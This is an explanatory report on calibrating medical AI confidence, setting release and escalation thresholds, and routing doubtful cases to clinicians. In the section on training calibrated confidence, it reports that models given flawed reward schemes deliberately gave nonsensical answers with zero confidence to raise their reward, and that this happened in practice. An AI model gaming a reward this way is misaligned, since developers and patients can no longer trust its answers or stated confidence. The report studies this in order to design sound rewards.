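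If the new patient resembles the 99 earlier ones, the score of that patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions when added to the list. It therefore has a 90% chance of falling in the first 90, which gives the guarantee. This holds for any model, but a bad model produces larger sets, and a set of twelve diagnoses may be useless to a doctor even if it contains the right one.

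A set with several diagnoses signals uncertainty. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) treats an empty set as a sign that a case is too unusual to classify. With the score used here, a set can also be empty because the model gave each of many diagnoses a low probability.

*Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) set up a test of this method on medical multiple-choice questions, using 30% of each dataset to find the cut-off, with a target of 90%. The method is easy to apply when the options are already listed. Free-text diagnosis first requires a way to generate candidate diagnoses, and the resulting set cannot include a diagnosis that was not among them.

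The 90% is an average over patients. Among 1,000 patients, the sets might contain the right diagnosis for 855 of the 900 with common illnesses (95%) but only 45 of the 100 with rare ones (45%). The total is 900, so the guarantee holds even though most patients with rare illnesses get a set that omits their disease. The 90% is also an average over possible calibration samples. With only 99 cases, the true rate for a particular cut-off could easily be 87% or 93%.

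The argument also requires the new patient and the earlier ones to be exchangeable. *Data-Driven Calibration of Prediction Sets in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) defines this to mean that shuffling the order of the cases would not change their joint probability. If the hospital starts treating older patients, or patients begin to describe their symptoms directly to the system, the new cases no longer look like a random draw from the same pool, and the 90% may not hold.

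### Limiting errors among released answers

A hospital that wants to release single diagnoses without review needs a limit on the error rate among those diagnoses, which conformal prediction at 90% coverage does not provide. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 patients get a set with only one diagnosis. Coverage of 90% allows 100 misses across all 1,000 patients, and all of them could fall among those 300, so a third of the single diagnoses could be wrong.

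A variant called Learn-then-Test limits the error rate among the released answers themselves:

1. List the possible confidence thresholds.
2. For each, count the wrong answers among the local cases at or above it.
3. Calculate an upper limit for the true error rate, allowing for chance and for the number of thresholds tried.
4. Use the lowest threshold whose upper limit is within the acceptable error rate, which the hospital must choose according to the harm an error could do.

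In the 1,000-answer example, 60 of the 600 top-scored answers were wrong, an observed error rate of 10%. After adjusting for the three thresholds tested, the upper confidence limit on the true error rate is about 13%. The hospital could therefore guarantee, with 95% confidence, an error rate of at most 15%, but not 10%.

Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) tested this in *Adapt or Calibrate?* on five open models and three sets of medical image questions. When they chose the lowest threshold with an observed error rate of 20% or less, without allowing for chance, the error rate on new questions exceeded 20% in 409 of 778 tests. With Learn-then-Test, which allows for chance, it exceeded 20% in one of 210 tests. With a fixed threshold of 0.8, chosen without local data, it exceeded 20% in 12 of 28.

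The researchers also compared two ways to use about 1,000 marked questions. The first used all of them to set the threshold for an existing error predictor, which uses the model's activations. The second used half to train a new predictor and the other half to set its threshold. The table shows the share of answers each approach could release on one set of radiology questions with a 20% error limit.

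| Model | Accuracy | Threshold only | New predictor and threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-14B | 72.3% | 30.5% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.4% | 54.1% | 64.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 64.6% | 38.2% | 52.3% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 51.8% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 47.5% | 0% | 0% |

With fewer cases, training a new predictor can reduce the share of answers a model can release. With 500 questions, Qwen3-VL could release 48.7% of its answers using the threshold alone, but only 5.1% when half the questions were used to train the predictor.

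An error rate of 20% would be far too high for most medical uses, but stricter limits left few answers to release. At a 10% limit, at most 26.9% of any single model's answers could be released. At 5%, none could. Meeting a strict limit requires many cases as well as good confidence scores. With 100 thresholds to test, guaranteeing an error rate of at most 5% takes about 150 released answers with no errors.

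Several questions about the same patient provide less evidence than the same number of questions about different patients. The radiology set had about 12 questions per image. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues treated each image as one case and set one threshold for all five models, the share of answers they could release fell from 6.8% to zero with the threshold alone, and from 37.6% to 30.6% with a new predictor. The guarantee no longer holds if the scanner or the mix of patients changes. The hospital then has to mark new cases and set the threshold again.

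### Training a model to state calibrated confidence

Developers can also train the model itself to state better confidence, which can improve both calibration and discrimination. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, had small open models answer trivia questions, state their confidence p, and receive a reward of

log(p) if the answer is right, log(1 − p) if it is wrong

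This method applies the pretraining penalty to the model's stated confidence, p, and the average reward is highest when p equals the true chance of being right. On trivia questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) of a Llama 3 model fell from 0.346 to 0.023.

The reward needs care if training can also change the answers. With the log reward alone, a model that is 60% sure can do better by deliberately giving a nonsensical answer with a confidence of zero, which is perfectly calibrated. Bani-Harouni and colleagues avoided this by fixing each answer before training the confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) instead combined a point for a right answer with a Brier penalty:

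1 − (1 − p)² if right, −p² if wrong

A model that honestly reports its chance p of being right then earns an average reward of p², so the answer most likely to be right always has the highest average reward. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that the scheme fails if the Brier penalty has a weight above 1. At a weight of 2, an honest model with a 30% chance of being right earns −0.12 on average, while a deliberately nonsensical answer given with zero confidence earns 0. They found that models exploited such flaws in practice, on non-medical questions.

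*Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2026) applied the log reward from *Rewarding Doubt*, an earlier paper by the same team, to radiology. It trained a small version of MedGemma on 3,000 chest X-ray studies to rate its confidence in its own reports. On new cases from the same collection, the ECE fell from 0.642 to 0.106. *Just how sure are you?* trained the same model on 4,000 medical image questions, including some with the image blacked out, so that its confidence would fall when the evidence was missing. On new questions from the same set, the AUROC improved from 0.628 to 0.926, but the ECE worsened from 0.146 to 0.184.

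These are the results on datasets that played no part in the training:

| Trained on | Tested on | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | MedQA (medical exam questions) | 0.448 | 0.115 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Medical image questions | PMC-VQA (image questions) | 0.445 | 0.097 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Medical image questions | MedXpertQA (harder image questions) | 0.656 | 0.184 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
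| Chest X-ray reports | IU-Xray (another X-ray collection) | 0.310 | 0.034 | Not reported | Not reported |

Calibration improved in every row, so the training carries over to new material. Discrimination carried over less well, and on the hardest questions, where the model was right less than a quarter of the time, its confidence still could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Separate error predictors may transfer worse. One trained on the same trivia had an ECE of 0.019 on trivia but 0.210 on MedQA.

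The radiology results also depend on what counts as correct. During training, a language model scored each report against a reference report. When three radiologists rated 50 reports, the trained model's confidence correlated at only 0.27 with their ratings, up from 0.07 before training. In a version that rated each sentence, the model gave its top score to 53 of 6,317 sentences, and the reference reports supported only about 64% of those.

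Developers can train a model this way only if they can change its weights, and most of these tests used small open models. A hospital that buys access to a commercial model can usually only correct its scores afterwards. Even a model trained this way needs to be checked on local cases, because a model with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.1 on new material can still have large errors in a single specialty.

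## Setting conservative decision thresholds

Once a medical AI system's scores are calibrated, the hospital has to set two thresholds. The escalation threshold is the probability of serious illness above which the system advises urgent care. The release threshold is the confidence above which the system gives an answer without a clinician reviewing it first. The hospital can derive both from how serious each possible mistake would be.

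### When to advise urgent care

Let p be the probability that a patient has an emergency, B the benefit of an urgent visit to a patient who needs one, and H the harm of a visit to a patient who doesn't. B includes the death and disability that prompt treatment prevents. H includes lost time, money and unnecessary tests. On average, advising urgent care does more good than harm when

p × B > (1 − p) × H

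which rearranges to

p > H / (H + B)

If B is 99 times H, the threshold is 1%. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* traces this approach in medicine to a 1975 paper by Pauker and Kassirer.

| Benefit of a needed visit | Escalation threshold |
|---|---|
| Equal to H | 50% |
| 4 × H | 20% |
| 19 × H | 5% |
| 99 × H | 1% |

In the earlier headache example, 50 of the 1,000 people who send the same message have an emergency, so each person's risk is 5%. At a threshold of 1%, the system should send all 1,000 to hospital, because the 950 unneeded visits do 950H of harm and the 50 needed ones do 4,950H of good. If B were only 9 times H, the good would be 450H, and the system should advise everyone to stay at home.

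B depends on how much prompt care helps as well as on how serious the illness is. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give a version of the formula that separates the two and adds the patient's own preferences:

threshold = (w × harm of treatment) / (share of bad outcomes that treatment prevents × risk of a bad outcome if untreated)

Here w is the weight the patient gives to the harm of treatment relative to the harm of the disease. Suppose 40% of untreated patients die or become disabled, prompt care prevents half of those outcomes, and an unneeded visit is as bad as a 0.2% chance of such an outcome. With w at 1, the threshold is 0.002 / (0.5 × 0.4), or 1%. If care prevented only a tenth of the bad outcomes, the threshold would rise to 5%. If care prevented half of them but the patient minded the visit twice as much as average, w would be 2 and the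 threshold would be 2%.

The 1% threshold applies to the probability of having the illness. Some systems instead predict the probability of a bad outcome, for which Djulbegovic and colleagues derive a separate threshold. In the same example, it is 0.002 / 0.5, or 0.4%. A hospital that applied the 1% threshold to the probability of a bad outcome would refer too few patients.

When a test can help doctors decide whether to treat, *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) sets two thresholds for the probability of disease. Doctors withhold treatment below the lower one, treat without testing above the upper one, and test in between. For a chatbot, the easiest test is a follow-up question, such as the one about a stiff neck.

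### When to release an answer

Now let p be the probability that an answer is right, E the cost of releasing a wrong one and R the cost of having a clinician review it. If the reviewer catches every error, review always costs R, while release costs (1 − p) × E on average. Release is cheaper when

p > 1 − R/E

This is Chow's rule (Chow, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, 1970). If a released error is 20 times as bad as a review, the threshold is 0.95. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) notes that either choice is optimal exactly at the threshold, where releasing and reviewing have the same expected loss.

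Chow's rule applies the escalation formula, H / (H + B), to human review instead of urgent care. If R is the burden of a review and E is the harm from a wrong answer, an unneeded review does harm R and a needed one has a net benefit of E − R. The threshold is therefore R/E. When E is 20 times R, a clinician should review any answer with more than a 5% chance of being wrong.

The rule fails if the scores are miscalibrated. In the 1,000-answer example, the system gave 600 answers a confidence of 0.95, and 60 of those were wrong. A hospital that trusted the scores would release all 600 and review the other 400. The errors among the released answers would come to 60 × 20R = 1,200R, whereas reviewing all 600 would come to 600R.

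| Policy | Reviews | Released errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 1,000R | 0 | 1,000R |
| Release answers with a stated confidence of 0.95 | 400R | 1,200R | 1,600R |
| Release everything | 0 | 4,000R | 4,000R |

The hospital derived its threshold correctly, but the scores were overconfident, so automating cost 60% more than not automating. If the scores had been accurate, 30 of the 600 answers would have been wrong, and the total cost would have been 1,000R.

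Recalibration prevents this loss, because the hospital then releases nothing and reviews all 1,000 answers for 1,000R. Recalibrating each specialty separately does better. The 400 skin answers in the top group were right 98% of the time, so the hospital can release them at a cost of 8 × 20R = 160R and review the other 600 for 600R. The total is 760R, which is 240R less than reviewing everything.

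Small errors in a score matter only near the threshold. According to *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), Chow's rule requires only knowing which side of the threshold the true probability is on. With a threshold of 0.95, scoring an answer 0.99 when it is really 97% likely to be right doesn't change the decision, but scoring an answer 0.96 when it is really 93% likely to be right does.

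### Reviewers who miss errors

Clinicians don't catch every error. If a reviewer misses a share m of them, review costs R plus (1 − p) × m × E, and the release threshold becomes

1 − R / (E × (1 − m))

When E is 20R and m is 0.5, the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.90. The 600 top-scored answers are right 90% of the time, so they are exactly at the break-even point. Releasing them still costs 1,200R, and reviewing them now costs the same, with 600R for the reviews and 600R for the 30 errors the reviewer misses.

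The threshold falls only because review has become less useful, so a lower threshold should not be read as permission to automate more. With this reviewer, checking all 1,000 answers costs 3,000R instead of 1,000R, because 100 errors get through. Finding a better reviewer would save far more than adjusting the threshold. If m reaches 0.95, the threshold falls to zero and every answer would be released under the formula. The hospital should then ask whether to use the system at all, since the formula does not include the option of not using it.

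Reviewers can also replace right answers with wrong ones. If the reviewer in the example changed 1% of the right answers to wrong ones, the threshold would fall further, to about 0.88. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports such a loss when a larger language model acted as the reviewer on questions about biomedical evidence. Passing 10% of the prompts to the larger model lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 92.9% in one setting, but raised it from 79.6% to 80.0% in another.

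### Net benefit and decision curves

Net benefit measures whether a system improves decisions at a given threshold t. Its formula is

Net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

where n is the number of patients. For triage, a true positive is an emergency sent to hospital and a false positive is an unneeded visit. The weight t / (1 − t) equals H/B, so at a threshold of 1%, 99 unneeded visits cancel out one needed visit.

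Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have an emergency, and the threshold is 1%. Two triage systems each send 600 patients to hospital.

| Policy | Emergencies sent | Unneeded visits | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Send everybody | 50 | 950 | 0.0404 |
| System A | 49 | 551 | 0.0434 |
| System B | 45 | 555 | 0.0394 |

System A misses one emergency but avoids 399 unneeded visits, which is worthwhile given how the two errors are weighted. System B misses five emergencies and does worse than sending everyone for a visit, even though it finds 90% of emergencies.

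*Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) shows that two simple checks give the same verdict. A system beats sending nobody if the share of emergencies among the patients it sends is above the threshold. It beats sending everybody if the share among the patients it keeps at home is below the threshold. Of the 400 patients System B keeps at home, 5 (1.25%) have an emergency, so it fails the second check at a threshold of 1%. The release policy in the 1,000-answer example fails the same way, because 10% of the released answers were wrong and the limit was 5%.

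Hoessly also explains that overestimating risk is most likely to make a system worse than treating nobody when the decision threshold is above the overall rate of disease, while underestimating risk is most likely to make it worse than treating everybody when the threshold is below that rate. Triage thresholds for dangerous illnesses are very low, so underestimating risk is usually the bigger danger.

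A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, because people disagree about how harmful each kind of error is. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, suggest labelling the vertical axis "benefit" and the horizontal axis "preference". A worried patient might look at the curve at a threshold of 1%, and a patient who dreads hospitals at 10%. A system is easiest to recommend if its curve is highest over the whole range of reasonable preferences. One of Hoessly's examples, a model based only on age and blood pressure, does worse than treating everybody at thresholds between about 10% and 23%, but better than treating nobody at thresholds up to about 62%.

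A model can beat both simple policies and still need better calibration. In *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, Mishra, McClelland and colleagues cite a miscalibrated model that beat both but would have been substantially more useful after correction. They consider such miscalibration clinically harmful too. *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* reports that net benefit is especially sensitive to miscalibration near the threshold, so a hospital should concentrate its checks there.

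### Coverage and error in practice

Chow's rule requires E and R to be in the same unit, which is difficult when one is a patient's injury and the other is ten minutes of a doctor's time. Franc and colleagues describe two alternatives. A hospital can set an error limit for released answers and release as many as possible within it, as Learn-then-Test does. Or it can set the coverage, meaning the share of cases the system answers without deferral, and minimize the error rate. Setting the coverage suits a hospital with limited staff time, which is the situation *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) addresses.

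Franc and colleagues prove that the best policy in all three cases is to rank the answers by expected cost of error and release those below a cut-off. Any cut-off implies a ratio between the cost of an error and the cost of a review. If doctors have time to check only 400 of the 1,000 answers, the hospital releases the other 600, of which 10% are wrong. Assuming reviewers make no mistakes, that makes sense only if an error costs no more than ten reviews.

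A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among released answers at each level of coverage. For the 1,000 answers, the error rate is 10% at 60% coverage, 16.7% at 90% and 20% at 100%. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* proves that recalibration leaves this curve unchanged if it preserves the order of the scores. Such recalibration only changes which point a given threshold selects.

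*MedBayes-Lite* (2025) applied a fixed threshold of 0.7 to medical exam questions. Before its scores were corrected, an older biomedical model answered 54.1% of the questions and got 57.1% of those right. After correction, it answered only 10.0% and got 81.8% of those right. For every 1,000 questions, wrong answers fell from about 232 to 18, but right answers also fell, from about 309 to 82. The curves relating accuracy to the share of questions answered were nearly the same before and after correction, so a higher threshold on the original scores would have had much the same effect.

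For some models, no confidence threshold makes the error rate low enough. *Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight open models could tell if single slices of brain MRI scans showed a tumour or other gross abnormality. The study used 1,206 slices from 150 patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and tried every possible threshold on the models' stated confidence. No threshold gave any model an error rate of 5% or less, even though the researchers chose the thresholds after seeing which answers were right. With the error rate limited to 10%, Gemma-4-12B could answer 24.4% of the slices, and no other model could answer more than 2.5%.

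Gemma was more confident when it reported a tumour than when it reported none, but about equally confident whether it was right or wrong. Across patients and healthy volunteers, its confidence averaged 0.969 for correct tumour reports and 0.970 for incorrect ones. For reports of no tumour, it averaged 0.905 whether they were correct or not. For two of the eight models, releasing every "tumour" answer regardless of confidence gave more coverage at a 20% error limit than any confidence threshold.

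The same study shows how the choice of test subjects can mislead a hospital. On scans of healthy volunteers, InternVL2.5-8B met the 5% limit and Qwen2.5-VL-7B met the 20% limit without deferring anything, because they seldom reported a tumour. On the patients' scans, InternVL2.5-8B missed 58% of the abnormal slices and Qwen2.5-VL-7B missed 96%. The task was harder than normal practice, since a radiologist would see the whole scan, and some of the abnormalities were effects of treatment.

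A model trained for the task can do much better. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* tested a fine-tuned model that classified 966 of 1,000 images correctly. Its deferral rule withheld 18 answers, 12 of them wrong, which cut the error rate among released answers from 3.40% to 2.24%. If E is 20R and the reviewer makes no mistakes, the total cost would fall from 680R to 458R, compared with 1,000R for reviewing every image. The other 22 wrong answers were still released, and whether that is acceptable depends on what the errors were.

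A better score can improve coverage and accuracy together, which moving a threshold cannot normally do. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained a separate model to predict whether answers to trivia questions were right. Averaged over two thresholds, coverage rose from 20.2% to 30.9%, and the error rate among released answers fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. They scored the result with

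utility = coverage × (1 − error rate − threshold)

which is positive only if the released answers are right more often than the threshold requires. On trivia it was positive. On a second set of general questions, using the calibration from the first, it was negative, so the system would have done better by never answering.

### The case for a safety margin

A hospital could set its threshold higher than Chow's rule suggests, to allow for errors in its reliability estimates, if those estimates are too high more often than too low, or if it wants protection against a bad outcome as well as a low expected loss. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify a higher threshold if the hospital only wants to minimise expected loss, because releasing an answer that is equally likely to be 93% or 97% reliable has the same expected loss as releasing one known to be 95% reliable.

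Estimates are likely to be too high, partly because test questions are usually tidier than real cases. A hospital also releases the groups of answers that did best in its test, and some of those did well by luck. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors.

Rare severe errors are another reason to set a conservative threshold. Suppose one wrong answer in 60 is a missed case of meningitis that costs 2,000R, and the other 59 cost 20R each. The average cost of an error is then 53R, which raises the release threshold from 0.95 to 0.98. A hospital that examined 60 randomly chosen errors would have about a 36% chance of finding no missed meningitis, in which case it would set the threshold too low.

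It helps to count dangerous errors separately. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) counts a wrong answer as dangerous overconfidence only if experts had labelled the chosen option high-risk or unsafe and the model's confidence in it was at least 0.80. Lowering that cut-off raised the count, but the two safest test conditions remained the safest at every cut-off.

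The most principled way to set a margin is to use a lower confidence bound on accuracy instead of the observed accuracy, which is the counterpart of the upper limit on the error rate in Learn-then-Test. With a 95% bound, these are the results for skin answers that are right 98% of the time:

| Marked answers | Errors | Observed accuracy | Lower bound | Release at a 0.95 threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
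| 100 | 2 | 98% | 93.8% | No |
| 400 | 8 | 98% | 96.4% | Yes |

This margin shrinks as the hospital gathers evidence by marking more cases, whereas a fixed margin, such as always adding 0.03, stays the same.

However, a strict bound can reject a good system. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* applied such a bound to 11 models, using 200 marked questions for each of two tests. Only 3 of the 22 combinations of model and test qualified at a 20% error limit, and none qualified at 10%. Yet Qwen2.5-14B later answered 99.8% of new science questions with an error rate of 8.1%, which is within the 10% limit. The 200 marked questions were too few to prove that it would meet that limit.

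### The cost of too much caution

Over-triage also harms patients, because it fills emergency departments with people who could have stayed at home. ChatGPT Health over-triaged in 64.8% of the responses where staying at home was correct. One unneeded visit does little harm, but thousands lengthen the queue for patients with real emergencies. H therefore grows with the number of people the system sends to emergency departments, and a threshold derived for a single patient can be too low for a system with millions of users.

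Deferral also takes time, so R has to include the harm of waiting as well as the doctor's pay. If a patient asks at night whether to stop a drug that is causing a rash, an answer that is 94% likely to be right may be better than a certain one the next afternoon. A hospital should withhold an urgent answer only if someone can review it quickly.

Each increase in the threshold also removes fewer errors per extra deferral than the one before. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) restates Chow's result that the rate at which extra deferrals remove errors equals the error probability at the threshold. Deferring 100 more answers removes about 5 errors at a threshold of 0.95 but only 1 at 0.99, where the other 99 reviews confirm answers that were already right. A reviewer who sees almost nothing but right answers may also become less attentive, which would raise m.

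Boie and colleagues note that when language models defer based on confidence, they also withhold correct answers, so no single threshold is best everywhere. In the trivia experiment by Terven and colleagues, the original model's calibrated filter released only 2 of 2,000 answers at a threshold of 0.85. Both answers were correct, but few people would use a system that answers so rarely.

Excess caution can build up unnoticed when several people add a margin. Suppose the right threshold is 0.95, but the developer subtracts 0.02 from every score to be safe and the hospital also raises the threshold to 0.97. An answer now needs a 99% chance of being right, which implies that an error is 100 times as bad as a review, although nobody made that judgment. It is safer to keep the scores as accurate as possible and apply the margin once, at the threshold, where everyone can see it.

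### Different thresholds for different conditions

Doctors already use very different thresholds for different illnesses. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which can kill quickly, so doctors may treat it even when it is fairly unlikely. They want to be almost certain that a suspicious spot on the lung is cancer before giving chemotherapy.

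The release threshold should vary too, because the cost of an error depends on the answer. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) formulates Chow's rule with a cost that can differ from case to case. The costs below are illustrative and assume a perfect reviewer.

| Answer | Cost if wrong | Release threshold |
|---|---|---|
| "Go to the emergency department" | 5R | 0.80 |
| "This dose of vitamin D is safe" | 20R | 0.95 |
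| "You can stay at home with this headache" | 500R | 0.998 |

With a single threshold of 0.95, the system would release headache advice that was far too risky and withhold many useful warnings to go to hospital.

A threshold of 0.998 is hardly practical, because a hospital would need about 1,500 graded answers of this kind, all correct, to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.2%. Until it has them, a clinician should check this advice whatever its score.

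A threshold also applies only to the kind of score it was set for. When Tahermazandarani and colleagues removed the correct option from their questions, LLaMA-3's average stated confidence was 0.970, but the average token probability for its chosen answers was 0.280. For GPT-4o the two averages were close, at 0.863 and 0.883. A hospital that changes how it obtains the score therefore has to set the threshold again, even if the model stays the same.

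### Who should set the costs

Every threshold implies a judgement about how bad a missed diagnosis is relative to unneeded follow-up, even if nobody has stated it. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. He treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unneeded biopsy. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* considers thresholds from 5% to 30% for sending a breast sample to an expert. A missed cancer counts as 19 times as bad as an unneeded referral at the 5% threshold, and 2.33 times as bad at 30%.

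In *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024) rearrange the threshold formula to give a ratio of harms, because most people find a ratio easier to judge than the absolute harm of an injury. If the probability of disease is p, treatment is worthwhile only if failing to treat a sick patient is at least (1 − p) / p times as bad as treating a healthy one. For a woman with bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, they put the chance of a symptomatic infection at 6%, so a missed infection would have to be about 16 times as bad as unneeded antibiotics to justify treatment. They suggest making this comparison separately for health, public health and money, starting with whichever matters most, and for this patient they recommend waiting.

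Clinicians can help to estimate the ratio, but their usual decisions may not reflect it accurately. Djulbegovic and colleagues note that the thresholds doctors use in practice often differ from those the formula gives. One explanation is that people also try to avoid regret, which the formula ignores. A doctor who once missed a case of meningitis may send every patient with a headache to hospital. The doctor may have underestimated the harm of a missed case before, or may now be giving one memorable case too much weight.

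The developer of a model is poorly placed to decide alone how to weigh errors against extra reviews and visits. It doesn't know how busy a hospital's reviewers are or how far a patient lives from an emergency department, and it may gain from a threshold that makes the product look more capable or protects the company from lawsuits. A hospital knows what its reviews cost, but patients bear most of the harm from errors and unneeded visits, so they should have a say in the weighting. For a public chatbot with no hospital involved, the company has to choose a default. It could at least publish the ratio in plain words, such as "we treat a missed emergency as 99 times as bad as an unneeded visit", so that doctors and patients can object.

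## Deciding which cases go to a clinician

A threshold separates high scores from low ones, but a hospital also has to decide who checks the doubtful cases, how soon, and what happens if nobody does. This step, called routing, applies a rule to the information the system has about a case to determine where the case goes and with what time limit. The limits below are illustrative.

| Question | Confidence | Rule that applies | Destination | Time limit |
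|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this dose of vitamin D safe? | 0.97 | At or above 0.95, no other trigger | Patient, without review | None |
| Could my new tablets be causing this rash? | 0.82 | Below 0.95 | Pharmacist | 4 hours |
| Can I sleep off this sudden, severe headache? | 0.98 | Red-flag symptom | Emergency clinician | 10 minutes |

Each time limit needs a default action in case it runs out. For the headache, the system could tell the patient to go to the emergency department. It should not release the unchecked answer, because the trigger would then only have delayed it.

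### Why low confidence is not enough

In the 1,000-answer example, a release threshold of 0.95 sends 400 answers to review, including 140 of the 200 errors. The other 60 errors received the system's highest score, as did 540 correct answers, so no threshold can catch them without sending every answer to review.

A hospital therefore needs review triggers that work whatever the score is. Each trigger also causes false alarms, or reviews of answers that were already right. Under the cost rule from the previous section, a trigger breaks even at 19 false alarms per error caught if an error counts as much as 20 reviews, and at 499 if an error counts as much as 500.

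### Other review triggers

Red-flag symptoms are warning signs of an emergency, such as chest pain with breathlessness. A fixed rule that sends these cases to a clinician catches answers that mention the warning sign but still give false reassurance, as ChatGPT Health's did in the asthma scenario. Most people with a red-flag symptom do not have an emergency, so the rule causes many false alarms. A rule that only searches for keywords will also flag a patient who writes "no chest pain".

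A red-flag rule can't respond to a symptom the patient never mentions. A trigger for missing information covers some of these cases by listing what the system must know before it may answer, such as whether a patient with a headache has a stiff neck. The list has to be short. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses a language model to check its clinicians' notes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda made missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, trigger the most urgent alert. Penda tried the same for gaps in the patient's history, but this produced so many alerts that it had to relax the rule. The gaps were real, but filling them all would have changed the clinicians' work too much.

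A chatbot takes up less of clinicians' time if it first asks the patient for any missing information and calls a clinician only if the patient doesn't provide it. A rule that sent every incomplete first message to a clinician would have flagged about half of the conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely.

Unfamiliar inputs are cases unlike those used to test the system, such as a question about a newborn put to a system tested on adults. The system's confidence may stay high in such cases, as LLaMA-3's did when the right option was missing. The simplest check is to compare each case with a list of the languages, age groups and scanners covered by the hospital's tests. A statistical measure of how far a new case lies from the tested ones can catch subtler differences, but it also flags easy questions with odd spelling, and almost every free-text message is new in some way.

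Comparing answers from two models, or repeated answers from one model, reveals errors that are partly random. Suppose two models each get 800 of 1,000 questions right, and the hospital reviews every case where they differ.

| | Errors are independent | Models share half their errors |
|---|---|---|
| Cases flagged | 320 | 200 |
| First model's errors caught | 160 | 100 |
| False alarms | 160 | 100 |
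| First model's errors missed | 40 | 100 |

The table assumes that when both models are wrong, they give the same wrong answer. Models trained on similar data probably share many errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Repeated answers from one model are likely to share even more errors.

Disagreement between a model and a clinician can also trigger further review. In *ScreenTrustCAD*, a breast screening study described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was above a set level, the scan went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it.

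A review trigger for vulnerable patients, such as infants and pregnant women, covers people for whom an error is more likely or more harmful. Korom and colleagues found more treatment errors in younger patients. But in a later trial at Penda, 5% of patients were under one year old and 23% were under five, so reviewing every answer about a child under five would take more than four times as much work as reviewing only those about infants, and most of the answers would probably be right.

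The last trigger for review is an action that nobody can undo, such as an operation or a dose of a clot-dissolving drug. This trigger doesn't identify answers that are likely to be wrong, so if the system is usually right, most of these reviews find no error. But the hospital can predict how many there will be, and the errors they do catch are ones that a follow-up visit could not correct. Sometimes a hospital can limit the action instead, for example by allowing only small changes in dose between reviews.

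### Learned deferral

Using any of these triggers assumes that a clinician will do better than the system. *MPD²-Router* (2026), a study of glaucoma screening, argues that routing must also depend on whether the human is likely to improve the outcome. Learned deferral does this by using past cases to estimate whether the clinician or the system is more likely to be right about a new case.

Let s be the chance that the system is right about a case and h the chance that the clinician is. With E as the cost of an error and R as the cost of a review, deferral is cheaper when

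h − s > R/E

If clinicians are always right, h is 1 and this rule becomes the threshold rule from the previous section. If avoiding one error is worth 20 reviews, review is worthwhile only if the clinician is more than 5 percentage points more likely than the model to be right.

| Case | System right | Clinician right | Threshold of 0.95 | Learned deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rash | 90% | 98% | Review | Review |
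| Faint shadow on an X-ray | 90% | 91% | Review | Release |
| Rare inherited disease | 60% | 55% | Review | Release |

With the same costs and the same estimates of s, learned deferral never sends more cases to review than the threshold does, because it skips reviews that are unlikely to help. In the last row, it would release the system's answer because the system is slightly better than the clinician, but nobody should release an answer with a 40% chance of being wrong. That case should go elsewhere, such as to a specialist or for a further test.

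*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) describes CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), an early medical system for deciding which cases go to a clinician. It works alongside an existing AI system and doesn't need the scans. For each past case, it needs only the AI's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. From these it learns at which scores to rely on the AI and at which to defer to the clinician.

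On records from a UK breast screening programme, CoDoC gave 25% fewer false positives than two radiologists with an arbitrator, without missing more cancers, and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. In tuberculosis screening, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of the five commercial AI systems tested. These results were simulated using clinicians' opinions from existing records, and Google DeepMind (2023) calls the setting "hypothetical". In real use, radiologists would see only the cases CoDoC sent them, which might change how they read.

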